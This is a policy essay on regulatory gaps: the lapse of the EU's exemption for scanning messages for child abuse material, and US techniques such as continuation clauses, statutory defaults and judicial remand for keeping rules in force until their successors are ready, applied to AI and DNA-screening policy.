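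Meister concludes from the German figures that the exemption was unnecessary. That holds only as long as the largest companies are willing to scan on doubtful legal grounds. The conclusion is also awkward for opponents of scanning, because companies kept scanning messages during the gap while the exemption's safeguards, including the rules on complaints and published error rates, no longer applied. The GDPR's general protections remained in force.

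### The case against scanning

The basic privacy objection is that the software examines everyone's messages, including those of people not suspected of any crime. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, called it "warrantless, error-prone mass surveillance" when the Council endorsed voluntary scanning for the permanent law, according to Euronews (2025). In 2024 LinkedIn processed more than 22 million images and 2 million videos from the EU and found one item of abuse material. That makes scanning much harder to justify there than on Meta's services, where it found 1.5 million items that year.

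The error rates in the European Commission's report range widely:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Hash matches that reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Decisions reversed after a user appealed |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flags for grooming on which moderators took no action |

Meta's method misses every mistake that a user did not contest, so its low error rate is weak evidence of accuracy. Yubo's figures are for classifiers, which have to judge material nobody has seen before. Microsoft did not have enough data to calculate a rate.

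Even an accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms when abuse material is rare. In 2024 Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide and identified about 26,000 as abuse material, or one in 370,000. At that volume, a tool that wrongly flagged one innocent item in 100,000 would raise 96,000 false alarms, nearly four for every real case.

Another concern is that only slightly more than half of the reports that reach the BKA are relevant to criminal law, according to Meister, who treats the rest as false reports. Some probably are, but others may involve material that is illegal in the United States and legal in Germany, or a person whose age is unclear. Swiss police once said that less than 10% of the reports they received were relevant. NCMEC then checked the images and videos in every 2020 report it had sent them, and estimated that at least 63% of the image-based reports contained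 graphic abuse of children.

### The reply from child protection bodies

The IWF rejects the term "mass surveillance" because the software only looks for matches and warning signs, and nobody sees a message unless the software flags it. This addresses the fear that staff will read private conversations, but not the objection that a machine should not check them without grounds for suspicion. The exemption's own preamble states that the scanning interferes with the privacy of all users.

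The charity's stronger argument is that each time an image circulates, the person in it suffers again, and that a report may be the only lead to a child whom someone is still abusing. The IWF confirmed abuse material in 312,030 reports in 2025, 7% more than the year before. It adds that generative AI can now produce new images, which hash matching alone will miss. This makes classifiers more useful, although they make more errors than the other tools. The Parliament's March position would have restricted classifiers to cases where someone had already reported a suspicion.

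In a separate dispute over encryption, the IWF wants services to check pictures on the sender's side before encrypting them. The new exemption does not cover this, because it excludes messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". France voted for the regulation so that reports could resume but regretted how broad the exclusion was, according to its statement in the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026).

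### Has the temporary law replaced a decision?

Critics can argue that the exemption lets governments avoid deciding whether private messages should be open to scanning at all. Its history partly supports them. A measure meant to last three years will have been in place for most of the nearly seven years to April 2028. The Council did not settle its position on the permanent law until November 2025, and negotiations with the Parliament began that December, less than four months before the exemption expired.

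Letting the law expire did not force a decision either. Four months later the EU had another temporary law, which excluded encrypted messages and left the main question open. The Parliament's vote showed that a narrower exemption could win a large majority, so the law lapsed more because lawmakers failed to agree on its scope than because they chose to end scanning.

In autumn 2026, as negotiations resumed, the IWF launched a petition to press members of the Parliament for a strong permanent law. To prevent a third gap, that law would have to be in application by 3 April 2028, not just agreed by then. In both 2020 and 2025, the Commission proposed its stopgap little more than three months before the deadline, which was too late to prevent a gap.

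## How to keep a rule in force until its successor is ready

The EU's new exemption for scanning messages ends on 3 April 2028 whether or not a permanent law is ready. Legislators could instead have set it to end when the permanent law starts to apply. That would have ruled out a third gap, but it would also have let them delay the permanent law indefinitely. Most techniques for preventing gaps involve a similar trade-off.

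### Continuation clauses

A continuation clause keeps an old rule in force until its replacement takes effect. It takes only a sentence to write and works without further action. Congress included one in *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*, a law on the disposal of dangerous waste. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had 15 months to write stricter regulations on putting containers of liquid waste in landfills. Until these took effect, the existing requirements would "remain in force and effect" as they stood on 30 April 1983. Because Congress named a date, EPA could not weaken the old requirements while it worked on the new ones.

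EPA missed its February 1986 deadline and published the regulations in November 1992. Landfill operators had binding requirements throughout, but this left EPA with little reason to hurry. Presidents' emergency orders on export controls also left Congress with little reason to hurry.

A continuation clause keeps a rule legally in force, but officials can still decline to enforce it. The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for 18 months while Commerce told its staff to ignore it. GAO later classified that policy as a rule itself.

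An agency can also avoid a gap by repealing the old rule and issuing the new one in the same document, with the same effective date, as OMB did with its memo on agencies' use of AI. This doesn't require a statute, but the agency has to keep the old rule until the new one is ready. If a court later cancels the whole document, the repeal normally falls with the replacement and the old rule returns. Some agencies add a clause declaring that each part stands on its own, in which case the repeal could survive without the replacement and leave a gap.

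### Statutory defaults

The 1984 law also contained statutory defaults, which lawyers call hammers. Congress phased in a ban on disposing of hazardous waste in landfills, ponds and injection wells. Companies could still dispose of waste that they had treated to EPA's standards, or use a method that EPA had found safe for as long as the waste stayed hazardous.

| Wastes | EPA's deadline | If EPA missed it | What EPA did |
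|---|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | Ban | Set standards on 7 November 1986 |
| Liquids with metals, cyanides, acids or certain chlorine compounds | 8 July 1987 | Ban above set concentrations | Set standards for some on 8 July 1987; the statutory limits applied to the rest |
| First two-thirds of all other listed wastes | 8 August 1988 and 8 June 1989 | Landfill or ponds only at sites that met the standards for new ones, and only if the producer certified that it had no practical alternative | Set standards for some; the conditions applied to the rest |
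| Everything still outstanding | 8 May 1990 | Ban | Set standards on 8 May 1990 |
| Wastes listed after November 1984 | Six months after listing | Nothing | Missed the deadlines; issued rules between 1991 and 1998 |

EPA (1990) announced the last of the scheduled standards on the final day. In 1987 it had not decided whether to tighten the statutory limits on metals and cyanides, so those limits took effect automatically (EPA, *Land Disposal Restrictions for Certain "California List" Hazardous Wastes*, 1987). Companies could no longer put liquid waste in a landfill if it contained, for example, 500 milligrams of lead per litre. Congress had copied these limits from California's regulations to avoid long lawsuits over the right numbers.

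The deadlines in the last row of the table had no default behind them, and EPA missed them until the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, sued and obtained a timetable in a court settlement, according to EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*. Under the same statute, EPA was exactly on time for the deadlines that had defaults and years late for the others. This is good evidence that defaults work, but EPA may have neglected the newer wastes because it had put its staff on those facing a ban. In that case, the defaults changed the order of the work more than the amount.

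A default also gives companies that dislike regulation a reason to want the agency to finish its rule. Such companies normally gain from delay, but in 1990 those that needed to bury their waste wanted EPA's standards, which EPA expected to cost industry between $350 million and $440 million a year, because the alternative was a ban.

This approach requires legislators to draft in detail. *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*, a law journal article, compares the statute to a package of agency regulations. Congress also had to allow for a shortage of treatment plants, so it let EPA postpone a ban by up to two years. EPA could then give a company with a contract to build treatment capacity a one-year extension, renewable once.

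Even with a default in place, an agency can meet the deadline with a weak rule, and legislators can remove the default before it takes effect. The original start date of the EU's high-risk duties worked much like a default, since the duties would have applied with or without standards, and legislators moved that date six days before it arrived.

### Courts that leave a flawed rule in place

When a US court finds a regulation unlawful, it usually cancels it, which is called vacatur. The court can instead send the rule back to the agency and leave it in force in the meantime. To decide, judges weigh how serious the flaws are against how much disruption cancellation would cause.

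EPA's Clean Air Interstate Rule of 2005 would have made 28 states and the District of Columbia limit emissions of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides that drift into other states, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *North Carolina v. EPA* (2008). On 11 July 2008 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, found "more than several fatal flaws" in the rule and cancelled it. EPA asked the judges to reconsider, and in October they asked whether any party wanted the rule cancelled. On 23 December, the D.C. Circuit's *North Carolina v. EPA* (2008) restored the rule until EPA could replace it.

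Judge Judith Rogers explained why the court changed its mind. The July decision had assumed that other laws would soften the loss of the rule, but the parties showed that states had built their plans for meeting ozone and soot limits around it. The court came close to opening a gap, because the first annual limits were due to start nine days after it reversed course.

The judges refused to set EPA a deadline but reminded the challengers that they could return to seek an order compelling it to act. EPA issued a replacement in 2011, but lawsuits delayed it until 1 January 2015. The flawed rule therefore stayed in force for just over six years after the court restored it.

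This technique needs a lawsuit and a willing court. It helped in 2008 partly because EPA wanted to keep its rule, and it doesn't help when the government itself withdraws one. It can even prolong a gap if a court finds a repeal unlawful but leaves the repeal in effect while the agency reconsiders.

### How far courts restrain a withdrawal

The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" agency decisions. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court applied this test to a repeal. The Transportation Department had ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts starting with the 1982 models. Reagan's officials withdrew the order in October 1981 because most manufacturers planned to install automatic belts that owners could detach. The Court held that the department should have considered requiring airbags instead,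 and that an agency needs good reasons to repeal a rule, just as it does to make one.

The ruling did not bring the requirement back. The department had to reconsider, and in July 1984 it issued a new requirement that began to apply to new cars in September 1986, five years later than originally planned. The successful lawsuit led to a replacement but did little for people who bought cars in the meantime.

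In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court made it easier for agencies to defend changes of policy. An agency must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but it need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It has to explain more if it rejects its own earlier findings of fact or if people have come to rely on the old policy.

People's reliance on a policy helped decide the best-known recent case, over Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA). This programme, based on a 2012 memo, let many immigrants who had come to the United States as children work and protected them from deportation. The Department of Homeland Security withdrew it in September 2017. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that officials had not properly considered how people had come to rely on the programme, or whether to keep the protection from deportation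 without the work permits. From January 2018, lower courts had ordered the department to keep renewing existing permits, so most participants never lost them, but new applicants could not join.

Under the DACA ruling, even a memo can have some protection from withdrawal if it gives people something concrete. But few of the AI rules applied long enough for anyone to rely on them heavily, and the EEOC's hiring advice created no rights to lose. The 2018 export control law exempts Commerce from this kind of court review, so exporters could not have used *State Farm* to challenge the handling of the Diffusion Rule. The Supreme Court also ruled in 1985 that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law.

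Executive orders have no such protection. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, so Trump did not have to give reasons for revoking Biden's AI order or consider what would follow. A court can strike down an order that breaks the law, but revoking a predecessor's order is seldom illegal.

Just Security describes agencies claiming that the 2024 *Loper Bright* ruling compels them to rescind regulations. This is another way agencies have recently tried to avoid the *State Farm* test, since an agency that has no choice need not weigh the harm of leaving a gap. But the Supreme Court said in *Loper Bright* that its earlier decisions upholding such regulations remain good law, so the claim is weak where a court has already approved the rule.

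### When Congress bars a similar rule

The Congressional Review Act bars an agency from reissuing a cancelled rule in substantially the same form, which can prolong a gap even when the agency wants to close it. In 2016 the FCC adopted privacy rules for broadband and phone companies that covered the use of customer data, security and the reporting of data breaches. Congress cancelled them all in 2017. In December 2023 the FCC adopted a rule on breaches alone, and industry groups sued, arguing that the cancellation barred it.

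Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reports that in August 2025 two of three judges on the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, upheld the new rule. They compared it with the entire cancelled rule, which covered much else, and found that the breach provisions also differed slightly, such as in an exception for good-faith mistakes. The dissenting judge pointed out that the Act defines a rule as "the whole or a part" of an agency statement. On the majority's reading, an agency could bring back a cancelled rule one piece at a time.

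On 31 July 2026, the full Sixth Circuit set that decision aside in *Ohio Telecom Ass'n v. FCC*, and it heard the case again in October. Michael Fragoso, who helped draft the 2017 resolution as a Senate lawyer, told the judges that Congress had meant to cancel the breach provisions and that Senate rules had not let it target them separately. That argument can also help the FCC, because if Congress can only cancel a whole rule, its vote is little evidence of whether members objected to any particular part. Max Sarinsky notes in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Congress Disapproved an Omnibus Rule* that some provisions of a long rule may have had no opponents.

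The ruling matters more now because cancellations make up nearly 20% of the laws passed by the current Congress, according to Sarinsky. Congress could have cancelled the Diffusion Rule in early 2025, when the rule was still recent enough. If it had, and if the challengers' reading were correct, BIS might have been unable to lawfully require licences in November 2026 for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, because the old rule had required them too. Commerce's press release was untidy, but it left BIS free to write a successor.

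Congress can also use the Congressional Review Act to end a gap, because cancelling a repeal restores the earlier rule. In September 2020 EPA removed its limits on methane from parts of the oil and gas industry, and Congress cancelled the repeal in June 2021. The president must be willing to sign the resolution, so this generally works only after an election.

### Overlapping duties

The dissenting judge in the telecoms case also argued that there was no gap to fill, because carriers already had to report breaches under other federal rules and state laws. But overlapping rules often preserve a rule's main duty without its details. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the FCC's rule covers more kinds of data than many state laws and that its 30-day deadline is shorter than most of theirs.

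Overlapping rules from other jurisdictions are the most dependable protection when the federal government reverses its policy, because nothing has to trigger them. After Trump revoked Biden's AI order, developers of the largest models were still subject to the EU's AI Act and later to California's law. But the EU's duties apply only to companies that sell there, and Congress can override state laws.

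Grants and contracts can keep a duty in force on a smaller scale, as the screening terms in some DNA buyers' grants did in 2025. An agency that expects its rule to be reversed could write a duty into its multi-year agreements before its leaders leave office. However, those agreements bind only their parties, and the government can usually amend or end them early.

### Evidence on how long rules last

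About three-quarters of all executive orders have never been revoked by a later order. Sharece Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017) examines why some orders last longer than others, considering both the features of each order and changes in the politics around it. According to PoliSciData's *How Do Executive Orders Survive*, the study covers all revoked orders from 1937 to 2013 and uses survival analysis, which estimates the chance of something ending in a given year if it has lasted until then. The strength of the president's veto threat was one significant predictor of how long an order lasted.

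A sample of only revoked orders can be used to study how quickly presidents revoked them, but not how likely an order is to survive. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders that the White House called obsolete or inactive. These made up about 23% of all the revocations in the study, and the main results are weaker without them.

Averages like these predict poorly what happens to a contested order after a change of party. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in 2001, Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's in 2017. Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memos on his first day back in office in 2025.

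Regulations have done better, at least in court. Earlier studies found that agencies win about 70% of challenges to their decisions. Davis Noll (2021), in *Tired of Winning*, found that the first Trump administration won only 23% of the rulings on its agency actions. For deregulatory rules alone, Brookings counted one win and 18 lost or abandoned cases by late 2018, a success rate of 5%.

Many agencies lost in court because they had exceeded the powers Congress gave them, the most common reason for losing in Davis Noll's data. Others skipped public comment or ignored the benefits the public would lose with the old rule. Courts also blocked delays, as in 2017, when an appeals court rejected EPA's claim to an "inherent authority" to suspend a finished rule. The Trump administration won less often than the usual 70% of the time, even before judges appointed by Republicans, and its record did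 not improve on appeal.

In a New York Times story reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2020), two supporters of deregulation argued that the New York University institute's count scores a case as a loss whenever the court finds any flaw, although courts often let the policy go ahead. The objection is fair when measuring gaps, because a repeal that stays in effect after a court defeat still removes the old rule. The count is also biased in the other direction. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Environmental Record Marked by Big Losses, Undecided Cases* reports that the largest environmental rules were still in court when the term ended, so they appear as neither wins nor losses.

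The tallies since 2025 cover lawsuits of every kind, from immigration to spending, so they are weaker evidence about withdrawn rules. Legal Planet (2025) reports that the administration lost 26 of 27 rulings in federal trial courts in May 2025, up from between two-thirds and three-quarters of rulings before that. Raw Story's *Experts in awe as Trump racks up 'remarkable' record of court smackdowns* cites a New York Times count showing that about two-thirds of rulings went against the administration in its first year. It also reports that appeals judges appointed by Trump sided with him in 133 of 145 rulings, so some of the early losses may be reversed on appeal.

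The number of rules the administration has withdrawn is hard to determine. The White House claimed 129 deregulatory actions for each new regulation over eight months, but George Washington University researchers found that its counting method inflated the ratio, according to Government Executive (2026).

### The DNA screening instruction, redrafted

Trump's 2025 instruction to revise or replace the DNA screening framework did not say what applied in the meantime or what would happen if officials missed the 90-day deadline. Three sentences could have settled both points:

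> (a) Each requirement of the 2024 framework, as it stood on 5 May 2025, remains in force for all federal life science grants until the matching requirement of a revised framework applies.
>
> (b) If OSTP has not issued a revised framework by 3 August 2025, suppliers must screen sequences of 50 nucleotides from 3 February 2026 instead of 13 October 2026. OSTP may delay the February date once, by up to six months, if it finds that too few suppliers can comply.

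| Date | What happened | Under the redraft |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May 2025 | Universities cannot tell whether the old condition applies | The old condition applies |
| 3 August 2025 | OSTP misses the deadline, with no consequence | OSTP misses the deadline; suppliers have 184 days to prepare for the stricter standard |
| 3 February 2026 | Nothing | The stricter standard applies, 252 days early |
| 5 November 2026 | OSTP's new policy appears to end the old condition, but its own requirements phase in over 340 days | The old condition continues, requirement by requirement |
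| 11 October 2027 | All the new requirements apply | All the new requirements apply, and the old condition ends |

The continuation clause would have removed the 549 days of doubt. Its last few words matter just as much, because if the old framework ended when OSTP issued the new one, grantees could still face the second gap of up to 340 days.

The default would have given suppliers and universities a reason to press OSTP for an answer. Some suppliers would have struggled to comply, since even in 2026 not all screening software could reliably detect sequences that short. Some laboratories might have had trouble finding a supplier if the default could not be delayed.

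The redraft would not have made officials write a better framework. OSTP could have satisfied clause (b) on day 89 by reissuing the old text with a new date, or by issuing a weaker text. Trump could also have deleted both clauses at any time. The redraft guards against neglect, which seems to be what happened. A president who wanted no screening could still have ended it openly.

### When keeping the old rule pays

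Suppose that in each month a successor has the same probability *p* of arriving. The expected wait *W* is one month plus, if nothing arrives, another wait of the same expected length:

*W* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*W*, so *W* = 1/*p*.

If *p*, the chance that the replacement arrives in a given month, is 10%, the expected wait is ten months. OSTP's 549 days, about 18 months, match a *p* of about 5.5%. For the expected wait to be 90 days, *p* would have to be about 33%.

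Let *c* be the monthly cost of keeping the old rule and *h* the expected monthly harm of having none. Over an expected wait of 1/*p* months, keeping the rule costs *c*/*p* and dropping it causes *h*/*p* in harm. Keeping the rule is therefore better whenever *c* is less than *h*, however long the successor takes. A longer wait only increases the difference between the two totals.

In a hypothetical example, a DNA screening rule costs laboratories and suppliers $200,000 a month. Without it, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each month of an outbreak that does $50 billion of damage, an expected harm of $500,000 a month. Over 18 months, keeping the rule would cost $3.6 million, while dropping it would cause $9 million in expected damage.

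The result depends almost entirely on the assumed probability of one in 100,000, and nobody knows the true figure. If it is below one in 250,000, the rule is no longer worth keeping, so two officials who agree on every other number can still reach opposite conclusions.

The calculation also assumes that the old rule does not affect how fast the new one arrives, which the export control lapse makes doubtful. If officials would take 18 months with the old rule in place but only six without it, keeping the rule still costs $3.6 million while dropping it costs $3 million, so dropping it is better. A default helps here because it can keep officials under pressure while the old rule remains in force.

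### The case for easy reversal

Critics argue that AI changes too quickly for durable rules. Biden's officials, for example, intended their reporting threshold for future models, but a developer had probably passed it within months of Commerce's proposed rule. Officials who must keep an outdated rule while they draft a new one may spend months enforcing the wrong requirements.

The Diffusion Rule is the best example for this side. With a continuation clause, the Trump administration would have had to enforce Biden's caps on chip sales for the 18 months it took to write a replacement. An administration that believed the caps were driving customers to Chinese suppliers would have put *c* well above *h*. Even so, it could have explicitly kept the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies and dropped the rest.

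The democratic argument is stronger. Elections matter less if an outgoing government can bind its successor. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and voters elected Trump. Continuation clauses also give people who prefer the old rule a reason to sue over the new one, since a lawsuit can prolong the old rule.

These objections apply most to techniques that make a rule hard to change, such as requiring a supermajority for repeal or giving the power to repeal to officials whom the president can't dismiss. Under a continuation clause in an ordinary statute, a new government can still write a much weaker rule and bring it into force as soon as the usual procedure allows. But it can't remove the old rule first and decide on a replacement later.

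Some voters want no rule at all, and a clause that ended the old rule only when a replacement arrived would deny them that. The remedy is a third way to end the old rule, in which the government publishes its reasons for deciding that the subject needs no rule. Congress included something similar in 1984, when it let EPA lift a ban by finding a disposal method safe. New officials would still need time to write their reasons, and the old rule would bind companies until they did. That delay is a drawback, but a few months of it is easier to defend than 549 days in which nobody could say what the rule was.

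### Proposals for AI

Most 2025 and 2026 proposals for lasting AI rules, including Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, rely on a statute because a new president cannot revoke one. But a statute that leaves the details to an agency can still produce a gap if the agency is late, and the FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties while the Commerce Department writes the federal rules. The bill could include a default that makes California's requirements the minimum until Commerce finishes.

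The DNA screening law that the Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes could also include a default. If Commerce missed its deadline to write the rules, the November 2026 policy's list of approved suppliers could automatically extend to private buyers.

California has already enacted something close to a continuation clause. SB 53 requires developers to report incidents to the state until the state designates a federal rule that is at least as strict. Trahan's revised bill would let states keep stricter laws, so developers in those states would still have to report incidents if a later administration stopped enforcing the federal duties.
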